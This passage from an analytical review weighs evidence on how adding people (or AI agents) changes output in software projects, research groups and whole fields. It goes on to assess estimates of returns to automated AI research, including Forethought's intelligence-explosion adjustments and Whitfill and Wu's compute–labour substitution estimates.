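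They then looked for signs of coordination overhead by linking two developers whenever one changed a line that the other had last edited, and comparing how quickly these links multiplied as projects grew. Specs, a catalogue of more than 7,000 software libraries, had little overlap because small separate groups maintained the entries. ZF2, a framework for building websites, was much more integrated, and its developers increasingly had to edit one another's code as the team grew. The fitted exponents imply that doubling the team was associated with an 84% rise in total output at Specs and a 46% fall at ZF2.

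This fits Brooks's argument about communication, but the two projects are extreme cases. ZF2 also required thorough tests and documentation, which could have slowed its developers while improving the software. Across 48 projects, output per person tended to fall more steeply where links grew faster, though the relationship was loose.

### Why similar data gave opposite answers

Maillart and Sornette replied in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) that much of the disagreement came from the choice of projects. Of the 164 projects in the first study, 134 had fewer than 50 developers, whereas the second study excluded projects that small. They concluded that returns increased for up to 30–50 people working at once, and that returns might decrease in larger projects.

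The two sides also disagreed about what to count. Scholtes and colleagues objected that developers in large teams split their work into smaller commits to avoid conflicts, which makes those teams look more productive. They also argued that n active developers must make at least n commits, so total commits must grow at least in proportion to the team. Maillart and Sornette showed that the second argument is wrong. In their example, 5 developers make 32 commits and 25 developers make 86. Both groups average more than one commit per developer, but the larger group makes only 2.7 times as many commits with five times as many people. They added that counting characters is also flawed, because a tiny edit can fix a serious security hole.

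In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) tested whether the choice of projects explained the two studies' conflicting results by applying each study's method to the other's projects, and found that the method mattered more. Scholtes and colleagues' method showed decreasing returns in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette and colleagues' study. Sornette and colleagues' method showed increasing returns in 55 of the 58 projects from Scholtes and colleagues' study.

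Gut and Goldman found a source of bias in each method. Sornette and colleagues had split each project into 250-day periods, estimated an exponent for each, and apparently averaged only the estimates that differed significantly from zero (p < 0.01). This removed many of the low values and raised the average. When Gut and Goldman included every period, the number of projects with decreasing returns rose from 4 to 30, out of 206 in the two samples combined. They also found that the measure of output had been the number of files edited in each commit, not the number of commits. One of the original researchers confirmed this.

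The bias in the other study came from the first months of each project. A developer may work alone for a year and then upload all the code to a new public project within a few days. The records then show a tiny team with a huge output, which makes later, larger teams look unproductive. Leaving out each project's first 330 days raised the number of projects with increasing returns from 29 to 76.

These corrections narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. On the combined projects, the corrected version of the first method still finds increasing returns in about 85% of cases, and the corrected version of the second in about 37%. Part of the remaining gap may come from the methods' different windows for measuring team size, a possibility Gut and Goldman did not test. The five-day window compares busy weeks with quiet ones, while the 295-day window compares periods when a project had more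 or fewer contributors, which is closer to the situation of a company deciding whether to hire.

### A sample with more large teams

Most collaborative projects on GitHub have only a few developers, so a random sample contains hardly any large teams. To avoid this problem, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, sorted projects into ten size groups and drew from each, which gave them 201 projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. They measured output over 42-week windows in eight ways, including commits, lines of code and the complexity of the program. They merged the accounts of developers who used several names, and dropped the largest and smallest 2.5% of commits to exclude most bulk uploads.

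Output per person fell as teams grew on all eight measures. In the simplest version of the analysis, each doubling of the team cut output per person by roughly 13–21%, so total output still rose by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7. Total output therefore grew in proportion to team size raised to a power of 0.66 to 0.80, far above the exponent of 0.14 that Scholtes and colleagues found.

The fall was steeper, at 22–30% per doubling, when Gote and colleagues compared teams whose developers edited the code of the same number of colleagues and spent a similar share of their edits on other people's code. This estimate is more useful for isolating the effect of size than for predicting what happens when a team grows, because growth usually also changes the number of colleagues whose code each developer edits. That number rose with team size up to about 50 developers and then levelled off, so large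 projects evidently keep most pairs of developers from having to work on the same code.

Developers who edited the code of more colleagues also produced more, which could explain why some studies find increasing returns. As a team grows from three people to fifteen, its members gain collaborators, which may raise their output more than crowding lowers it. A sample of mostly small teams can then show output per person rising with team size, even though it falls with size among teams whose developers have the same number of collaborators. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

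Editing other people's code was associated with lower output, and *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) treats it as coordination overhead. A developer who changes a colleague's code must first understand it. Dividing a program so that people mostly edit their own code might therefore help a large team more than shortening its meetings.

Murić and colleagues studied projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Gut and Goldman report that the study found increasing returns, which began to weaken above ten people. Murić and colleagues also calculated an "effective team size", which equals the headcount when everyone does the same amount of work and shrinks when a few people do most of it. A ten-person team has an effective size of less than two if one member does 91% of the work and the others do 1% each. Teams with a smaller effective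 size were more productive, which fits Brooks's advice to build a team around a few specialists.

### Commercial projects

Companies usually know who is on a team and how many hours each person has worked, which open-source histories don't show. *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development*, by Comstock, Jiang and Davies, uses a large database of projects to derive a formula for the effort a project requires. According to Scholtes and colleagues' review of the literature, the study covered more than 4,000 industrial projects and found that doubling the team did not halve the time needed, and that the best team size depended on the size of the project, among other things.

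This result supports decreasing returns, but not Brooks's stronger claim that extra people cause delay. If ten people need twelve months for a project and twenty need nine, the larger team finishes three months sooner but uses 180 person-months instead of 120. A company racing to release a product might willingly pay for the extra labor.

Scholtes and colleagues cite two other commercial studies with similar results. Maxwell and colleagues studied 99 European Space Agency projects with more than 5 million lines of code and found significantly lower productivity in larger teams. Blackburn and colleagues found a negative correlation between team size and productivity in a four-year study of projects in Japan, the United States and Western Europe.

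Researchers agree less about whether a large *project* needs more effort per unit of software than a small one. Premraj and colleagues found no significant evidence that large projects do, using data on more than 600 Finnish projects. Lavazza and colleagues discarded more than half the records in an industry database because of poor quality, and in most cases could not establish economies or diseconomies of scale in the rest. Projects written in Java and Visual Basic did show economies of scale. These results don't contradict those on team size, since a company can assign a large project to a small team and allow more time.

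The choice of which variable to predict can also affect whether a study finds economies or diseconomies of scale. Suppose effort is exactly proportional to the size of the software, but both measurements contain errors. A line fitted to predict effort from size will tend to be too flat, which looks like an economy of scale, while a line fitted to predict size from effort will also tend to be too flat, which looks like a diseconomy.

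### The Ringelmann effect

The French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann had men pull on a rope together and reported in 1913, decades before software teams existed, that each man contributed less as the group grew. Psychologists call this drop in output per person the Ringelmann effect. The group's total pull can still increase.

Ringelmann mainly blamed lost coordination, since people who pull at slightly different moments or in slightly different directions waste part of their strength. He also suspected lost motivation, which psychologists now call social loafing. People tend to try less hard when others share the responsibility and nobody can tell who did what. Researchers can separate the two causes by having someone pull alone while believing that others are pulling too. Any drop in effort must then come from lost motivation, because the person has nobody to coordinate with.

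Loafing and poor coordination also need different remedies. Recording each person's contribution might reduce loafing but won't make a tightly connected program easier to divide. Scholtes and colleagues studied only coordination, because they could not measure motivation from their data. Maillart and Sornette doubt that free-riding has a clear meaning among volunteers, who have no obligation to contribute. Poor coordination can also reduce the output of agents that edit the same code, whether or not anything like loafing affects them.

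### What these studies cannot measure

None of these studies assigned people to teams at random. Open-source projects that are doing well attract contributors, which makes large teams look better than they are. Managers may add people to projects that are in trouble, which has the opposite effect. Projects also tend to gain contributors as they age. By then the basic features already exist and the remaining work may be harder, so some of the apparent crowding (λ) could be rising difficulty (β).

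Errors in counting people can create a false decline in output per person. If everyone on a ten-person team uses two email addresses, the team can appear to have twenty members and half its actual output per person. Scholtes and colleagues identified developers by email address, so their estimates may include some of this error. Gote and colleagues merged accounts, which should have reduced it.

Most output measures also track quantity. Gote and colleagues found that most of their eight measures rose and fell together, so choosing lines instead of characters makes little difference. But a feature nobody uses still counts as output on all eight. They cite earlier work in which ranking developers by commits agreed poorly with their team leaders' rankings. A developer who spends a week reviewing a colleague's design and talks him out of a bad idea may leave no commits. Commits can also overstate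 developers' work, a growing problem now that bots and AI agents make them too. Gut and Goldman consider the influence of bots and agents on such measurements an open question.

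## Studies of research groups and whole fields as they grow

Commits measure how much code a team wrote but not whether it discovered anything. Studies of science instead count papers, patents and citations, which are closer measures of discovery, though a paper can be trivial and some citations are made out of courtesy. The results depend on whether one research group grows or a whole field does. A field can grow by adding new groups, so it may keep benefiting from extra people after its existing groups have become too large.

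### Laboratory size and output

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, compared the groups of 398 life scientists in the United Kingdom. Larger groups published more papers, published in journals with higher impact factors (the average number of citations per article), and received more citations, but a group twice as large scored less than twice as high on each measure. Group size had extremely weak links with impact factor and citations, so extra members seem to have increased a group's number of papers more than its influence.

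Cook and colleagues' analysis suggests that a funder would get more from starting new small groups than from enlarging existing ones, unless a postdoc or PhD student costs less than 20% as much as the scientist in charge. An AI agent that could do a student's work might well be that cheap, which would favour larger groups. But a scientist directing a hundred agents would be far outside the range of these data.

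Even in ordinary laboratories, output may stop rising once a group reaches a certain size. *Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion*, a study of university professors, estimated that publication rates peak in groups of more than six people. Only about 4–5% of assistant and associate professors and 9–10% of full professors worked in groups of six or more, so there is little data on groups beyond the peak. A curve with a peak also fitted the data only slightly better than a straight line.

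The review *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* found no consistent pattern among 12 studies of research teams. Three found increasing returns to scale, meaning that output grew by a larger proportion than inputs. Three found constant returns, three found diminishing returns, two found that productivity rose with size and then fell, and one was unclear.

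Cook and colleagues' figures are correlations, which may partly reflect that successful scientists attract money and staff. Comparing scientists who narrowly won a large grant with those who narrowly missed it would give better evidence about the effect of group size.

### Small teams, large teams and the disruption index

Counting papers gives a new line of research the same weight as a small refinement of an old one. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, tried to separate the two, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used the disruption index, which rests on the idea that when a paper replaces earlier work, later authors cite it and stop citing its sources:

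disruption index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. The index runs from −1, for work that only develops earlier ideas, to 1, for work that only disrupts them. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite it along with its references and 120 cite only the references, the index is 40/200, or 0.2. For software, one project counts as citing another when one of its main contributors copies the other's code to build on.

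Two physics papers with similar numbers of citations illustrate the difference. Most authors who cite Bak and colleagues' paper on self-organised criticality don't cite its references, because it started a new line of research. Authors who cite Davis and colleagues' 1995 experiment on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that occurs at very low temperatures, almost always cite the earlier work too. The experiment still won Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

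The preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), which covered more than 50 million works, reports that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Between one team member and fifty, it dropped by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Small teams also built on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract attention.

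Part of this gap arises because scientists do different kinds of work. But nearly two thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and controlled for the papers' content. The only consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mostly at conferences, which the data didn't cover. Most AI research also appears at conferences, so the finding may not apply to it.

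Critics argue that the index itself creates the pattern. Papers now have more authors and longer reference lists than they used to, and a longer list gives later authors more chances to cite one of the references, which lowers the index. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, adjusted for such changes and found that disruption rose with team size, but by only 0.09 standard deviations between teams of 2 and 25. They add that Wu and colleagues' percentile rankings hide how small the differences are, because almost all papers score close to zero.

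Wu has since helped write two replies. The first, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), attributed the critics' result to counting only citations from a paper's first five years, when small teams' work is often still gaining attention. For the same 676,831 papers from 2005, larger teams looked more disruptive when citations were counted over five years and less disruptive when they were counted over twenty.

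Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, estimated the effect of team size on the disruption index in 320 versions of the analysis, with different definitions, citation windows and controls. About 69% of the versions gave a statistically significant negative effect, as did 58 of the 60 they considered most plausible. But the effect was very small. Going from two authors to seven lowered the index by about 5% of a standard deviation, while the gap between the median scientist and one at the 90th percentile for disruption was 30% of a standard deviation.

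Huang and Xie resumed the argument in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as short as those of single authors, and disruption then rose with team size. They also devised a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. The mean score is 0.19 for single authors and 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested how well the index separates celebrated papers, such as Nobel Prize-winning ones, from ordinary papers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six collections of celebrated papers, the new index scored between 0.94 and 0.98, and the old one between 0.26 and 0.79.

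Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that identifying important papers is different from distinguishing disruption from development. The Bose–Einstein experiment scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 score positive on the new one. The new index averages a paper's scores against each of its references. A score can be negative only if more than half of the papers that cite the paper also cite that reference, which is impossible when the reference has few citations. A famous paper usually has many such references, and they outweigh the few important ones in the average.

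This objection is strong because the new index seems to measure fame as well as disruption, and large teams' papers collect more citations. Lin and colleagues also found that among papers with equally long reference lists, those by larger teams were still more likely to be strongly developmental. But that doesn't show that the differences are as large as the original study reported. Leibel and Bornmann's small negative effect is probably the most careful estimate, although it covers only papers from 2000 to 2005, mostly in the natural sciences and medicine.

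These comparisons bear more on how to divide up a given number of researchers than on how much one more scientist adds to a team, which none of them measures. Evans told UChicago News, in *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, that funders should support many "smaller and largely disconnected efforts", like venture capitalists who expect most of their investments to fail. Funding small teams may not be enough, though, since Wu and colleagues found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones.

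### Universities and nations

Larger organisations can add people by adding teams. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research*, a preliminary review by a group that studies the future of AI, compares eight studies of universities and countries. Most of the studies use data envelopment analysis, which rates each university or country against the best performers in the sample, given its inputs.

| Units compared | Activities | Returns to scale |
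|---|---|---|
| Countries, all R&D | Research | Increasing in more than two thirds |
| Countries, economics | Research | Increasing in all except the United States |
| Dutch universities, economics and business | Research | Increasing, constant or decreasing, depending on specialisation |
| British universities, economics | Research | Constant |
| Australian universities | Research and teaching | Constant in most |
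| American universities | Research and teaching | Decreasing on average |
| English universities | Research and teaching | Close to constant in most |
| Departments of a Taiwanese university | Research and teaching | Increasing in five departments, no overall result |

AI Impacts suggests that research efficiency may rise with size up to a point and then fall. Some universities may have passed that point, perhaps because of bureaucracy. Most countries could still gain from having more universities, since a country can double its researchers without doubling the size of any department. The United States may be an exception in economics because its research effort was already so large.

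The contrast could also be partly an artefact, because the national figures include some research outside universities and the studies measure output differently. A weakness of data envelopment analysis is that it always rates at least one university or country as fully efficient, even if all of them are badly run. Other evidence on institutions is more favourable to large ones. In the biomedical review, 9 of 13 studies of universities and research institutes found increasing returns and 3 found diminishing returns.

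Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs, including equipment, grow together, so these results don't apply to an AI company that adds agents without buying more computers for experiments.

### Research productivity across a whole field

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much progress fields get from their researchers over decades. (This is Charles Jones, whose growth model is the basis of the Jones-type law.) They define

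research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

For the economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the pay of highly educated workers, so spending on equipment counts as extra researchers.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth of about 35% a year held steady for nearly half a century. But by the time of the study, sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

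Bloom and colleagues estimated in a 2017 working paper that research productivity for chips fell by an average of 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. It fell about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. Across the American economy, research productivity fell 41-fold after the 1930s, as research effort rose 23-fold and the growth it produced slowed.

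Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a blog post, objects to treating constant percentage growth as the norm. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. It isn't surprising that this takes more people. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their paper's title would in some ways have been more accurate if it had been about exponential growth getting harder to achieve.

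The 18-fold figure also combines rising difficulty (β in the Jones-type law) with crowding among people working on chips at the same time (λ). If λ is 1, rising difficulty explains the whole fall. If λ is 0.4, crowding explains a factor of 5.7 and difficulty a factor of 3.2, which multiply to 18. The historical totals are the same in both cases.

If a manager doubled the number of researchers tomorrow, rising difficulty wouldn't change the proportion by which the new people speed up the work, because the next improvement is equally hard whether or not she hires them. Crowding would reduce the speedup, so the pace would double if λ is 1 but rise by only about 32% if λ is 0.4.

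The difficulty of finding further improvements matters later, because a faster team uses up the easier ones sooner. Bloom and colleagues suggest that this is why research productivity fell so quickly in semiconductors, where research effort grew greatly.

One way to measure crowding separately would be to look at progress soon after a sudden change in the number of researchers, before the remaining problems become much harder. Sequeira and Neves (2020) statistically review existing estimates of crowding in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* and note that the results vary so much that the size of the effect is difficult to assess.

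### The burden of knowledge

Research may also get harder because of researchers' own limits, rather than because good ideas are running out. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond to this burden of knowledge by studying for longer, or by specialising more narrowly and relying on colleagues for the rest. For example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture of the microprocessor but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who did.

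Jones found signs of both responses in American patents. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade. Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields from one patent to the next.

Teams were larger and inventors more specialised in fields where patents built on more earlier inventions, but the average age at first invention was about 29 in almost every field. Jones attributes the similar ages to people's ability to choose their field. Few would enter one that required many more years of study for the same expected income, so people in fields with more to learn specialise more instead of studying longer.

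Changing fields also seems to be getting harder. In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Jones presented evidence that papers and patents tend to have less impact the further their authors move from their previous work. For papers, this penalty was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

Much of this burden should be lighter for AI agents, because new copies of a trained model don't have to learn the material again. A model's training also covers far more fields than any person could study. One agent might therefore do the work of several human specialists, without the time they would spend explaining things to each other. Jones gives the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that suggested about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also treat AI as a way to search more combinations of ideas. They expect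 the benefits to differ between fields such as biology, which has plenty of data, and physics, which has few unexplained anomalies.

If agents avoid much of the burden, past data exaggerate how quickly research will get harder for them, because some of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured would have come from the time people need to learn and the narrowness of what each can know. None of these studies shows how much of the decline this explains.

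Agents would still face some of the same problems. Researchers keep publishing after a model's training ends, so agents have to look up the new results or developers have to train the model again. Some knowledge, such as why a laboratory gave up on an approach, is hard to find because nobody wrote it down. A large project can also need many workers because there is a lot to do. And after finding a promising combination of ideas for a new material, someone still has to make the material and test whether it is useful.

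Specialisation also helps to spread human researchers across different problems. In Jones's model, inventors in a crowded specialty each have fewer new ideas and earn less, so new researchers have a reason to choose another. Agents don't choose a career or earn an income, so a company has to give them different problems. Otherwise, thousands of copies of the same broadly trained researcher may work on the same one.

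## Estimates from the history of AI research

The history of AI research bears more directly on this question than evidence from open-source projects or biology laboratories. Records show how quickly algorithms improved, how many people worked on them and, less precisely, how much computing power those people had. Researchers have used these records to estimate r, the returns to software R&D, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. The main difficulty is that the workforce and computing power grew while algorithms improved, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

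### Returns to software R&D in five fields

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the Jones-type law to five kinds of software. For each, they compared how fast the software's efficiency grew with how fast the research behind it grew. Efficiency usually refers to the use of computing power, but in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, it doubles when the program needs half as much practice.

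| Field | Period | Efficiency growth | r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | Doubled every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Doubled every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | Doubled every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 1998–2018 | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
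| Stockfish (a chess engine) | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1, from the standard error |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, and its r is probably above 1. However, for every field except chess, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for the whole period. They started with a wide range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 37, and used that one rate to narrow it. The rate for SAT solvers is a guess, based on a statement in one paper's abstract that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and on the assumption that hardware improves twofold every two years.

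The estimate for chess uses much more data: 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency and daily counts of the tests its developers ran on proposed changes. The best-fit values are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. With that λ, doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31%. But each test uses computing power, so this λ reflects crowding among experiments at least as much as crowding among people.

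The chess data also show that the usual shortcut for estimating r can be far off. Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55% a year) by that of its testing (23%) gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the value from the full fit. The shortcut assumes that progress has settled into a steady pace, but Stockfish's efficiency was growing faster than could be sustained. With an r of 0.8, testing that grows 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%. The shortcut therefore implies that self-improving chess software would accelerate, while the full fit implies that it would slow down.

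For the other four fields, research input is the number of people who published papers on the subject. This is a poor measure. It counts a student's first paper and a leading researcher's best year equally, leaves out people who don't publish, and ignores computers. It also depends on how broadly the field is defined. Suppose efficiency doubles every year, the number of specialists in a new technique also doubles every year, and the number of people in the wider field doubles every two years. Then r is 1 if only the specialists count and 2 if everyone does. Rapid progress may also cause some of the growth in researchers, since people tend to join a field when it is advancing quickly.

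Better counts would still not let us estimate λ and β separately, because research input and technology have grown along such similar paths. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between the two in data on the whole American economy, so 67 years of data give only about as much information about the separate exponents as three years of independent data would. They could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. For image recognition, the 90% range for λ runs from 0.3 to 6, so a hundredfold increase in researchers might speed up progress by anywhere from a factor of four to a factor of a trillion.

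### Adjusting r for automated research

An r estimated from human researchers and growing data centres needs adjusting before it applies to agents on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from the image recognition estimate of 1.4. It raises this to between 1 and 4 because the estimate leaves out some kinds of improvement, then cuts it to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power would no longer be growing. It checks this by comparing the 28% median yearly improvement in algorithms of all kinds with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. That gives an r of 4, which Forethought recommends treating with particular caution.

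A little over four months later, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gave a number for each adjustment.

| Step | Change | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes agents more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Gains after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | Judgement | 3 |
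| The largest possible training run stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment is needed because a company can use a better training method to make a smarter model instead of a cheaper one. Forethought guesses that doubling training efficiency is as useful as having four times as many copies of an agent, or two doublings instead of one. Estimates were 1.7 doublings from small machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The second adjustment covers later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better tools for the agent.

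Forethought makes two of the reductions because hardware is fixed. Without new chips, a company can't increase the number of experiments it runs, so Forethought cuts its estimate from 4 to 3. The company also can't look for easy improvements at model sizes that nobody has tried before. To account for this, Forethought uses OpenAI's finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months instead of every 9. It applies the ratio of these two figures to reduce its estimate from 3 to 1.7.

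The last reduction assumes that software can improve tenfold about ten more times before it reaches its limits, and that r falls by the same amount each time until it reaches zero. Three such improvements by 2030 would lower r by 0.5.

The final estimate of 1.2 already accounts for labour being only one of two inputs. In the Jones-type law with σ = 1, it corresponds to λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and equal weights on labour and compute, which gives 0.5 × 0.6/0.25 = 1.2. Forethought considers values from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible and estimates about a 60% chance that the true value is above 1, which would mean that progress accelerates.

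The cut from 4 to 3 looks too small for the model that uses it. If experiment compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, equal weights would imply that half of past progress came from the extra compute. The estimate should then fall from 4 to 2, and the remaining steps would reduce it to about 0.8, so progress would slow. A cut of only a quarter is consistent with compute growing a third as fast as the number of researchers, but Forethought notes that the hardware available to researchers has increased massively.

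Forethought responds that the most useful experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown too, so companies can't run many more such experiments than before, and past progress can't have depended on running more of them. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on how one counts experiment compute.

Progress could still be fast if r were just below 1. In an example from the earlier Forethought report, r is 0.7 and software first doubles in one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

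The later report's values also imply that faster agents help more than extra ones. Thirty times as many researchers would speed up software progress 2.8-fold, while making each one think thirty times faster would speed it up 5.5-fold. The difference comes entirely from λ, which accounts for crowding. Forethought assumed a value of 0.6 for λ rather than measuring it, and applied it only to the number of researchers.

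### Estimating σ from what companies buy

Whether agents could make up for a shortage of experiment compute depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from how AI companies changed their purchases as prices changed. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should buy so much more compute that compute's share of its budget rises. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, it has little use for extra compute, and that share should fall.

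Suppose a company spends $10 million on staff and $10 million on compute. The price of compute then halves, and the company keeps the same staff. If σ is 2, it buys four times as much compute and spends $20 million on it. If σ is 1, it buys twice as much and still spends $10 million. If σ is 0.5, it buys only 1.4 times as much, and its bill falls to about $7 million. The general relationship is

ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

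so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu had 27 data points, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. The companies were OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the baseline version, compute's share of spending rose as compute got cheaper, which gives a σ of 2.58. More agents could then largely make up for a shortage of chips.

Their other version measures compute by the number of experiments it can run near the size of the largest models. If computing power becomes half as expensive but the largest model needs ten times as much of it, one such experiment costs five times as much. Whitfill and Wu calculate that these experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers, but companies have spent a growing share of their money on them. A company would behave this way if it couldn't replace experiments with people. The estimate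 of σ is −0.10, which they treat as zero because a negative value makes no sense in the model. If σ is zero, extra agents would add nothing without extra experiments.

The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether one assumes that a given amount of computing power remains equally useful for experiments when the largest models grow.

The data can't show which assumption is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute. They had one report that in 2024 OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training, and they applied that fraction to every company in every year. This makes the number of large experiments per training run constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which partly explains the very close fit of the second version (an R² of 0.98). Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that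 this version could be badly wrong if the fraction changed a lot over time.

The other data are rough as well. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the types of chip each company used are partly guesses. The slope is also hard to interpret, because if researchers became better at using compute, their pay and the compute per person could both rise, which would look like substitution. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using only the differences in pay that came from local wages for skilled workers, and the estimates barely changed, at 2.77 and 0.13.

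Most of their other checks gave similar results, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline estimate of σ fell to 0.89. A value below 1 limits what labour alone can add, but with equal weights the limit would be about 300 times the starting level, which would hardly constrain a company in practice. Whether σ is slightly above or below 1 matters much less than whether it is near 1 or near zero.

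### Where the efficiency gains came from

All of these estimates of r assume that researchers produced the gains in software efficiency, but work from 2025 and 2026 questions how much of those gains came from new algorithms.

Even the size of the gain is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates of how quickly the compute needed to train a language model of a given ability has fallen. The central estimates range from threefold to twentyfold a year, with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its own best guess is tenfold. Forethought's first report used estimates closer to threefold or fourfold. A tenfold yearly gain contains about twice as many doublings as a threefold gain, so it would roughly double r for the same growth in researchers.

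A tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that algorithms alone could produce such a gain, since the two models' designs are not that different. It thinks better training data explains a large part of it. Companies now filter their data heavily and spend billions of dollars on it, and they often train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example of this technique, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so some of the measured gain comes from not counting it.

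Larger training runs may explain another part. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

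Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements must partly overlap. Counting each agent's gains separately could therefore overstate what a large team has achieved. For example, if two agents working separately each find a method that halves training costs, using both methods may cut costs by much less than three quarters.

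Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains depended on scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Most later improvements helped small and large models about equally.

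Extending these trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

The first two gains grow with scale and account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For models trained with only 10^16 operations, about a millionth as much compute, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the whole period, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in hardware over a decade.

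This makes r harder to interpret. Researchers published the Transformer in 2017, but its measured advantage kept growing for years as companies bought more chips. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in researchers attributes that increase to the newer researchers. In principle, a model trained in 2017 at the scale of those 2023 models could have had the Transformer's whole 352-fold advantage, and the other changes in the list add only about tenfold. An automated company with fixed hardware couldn't rely on larger training runs to make old inventions more valuable.

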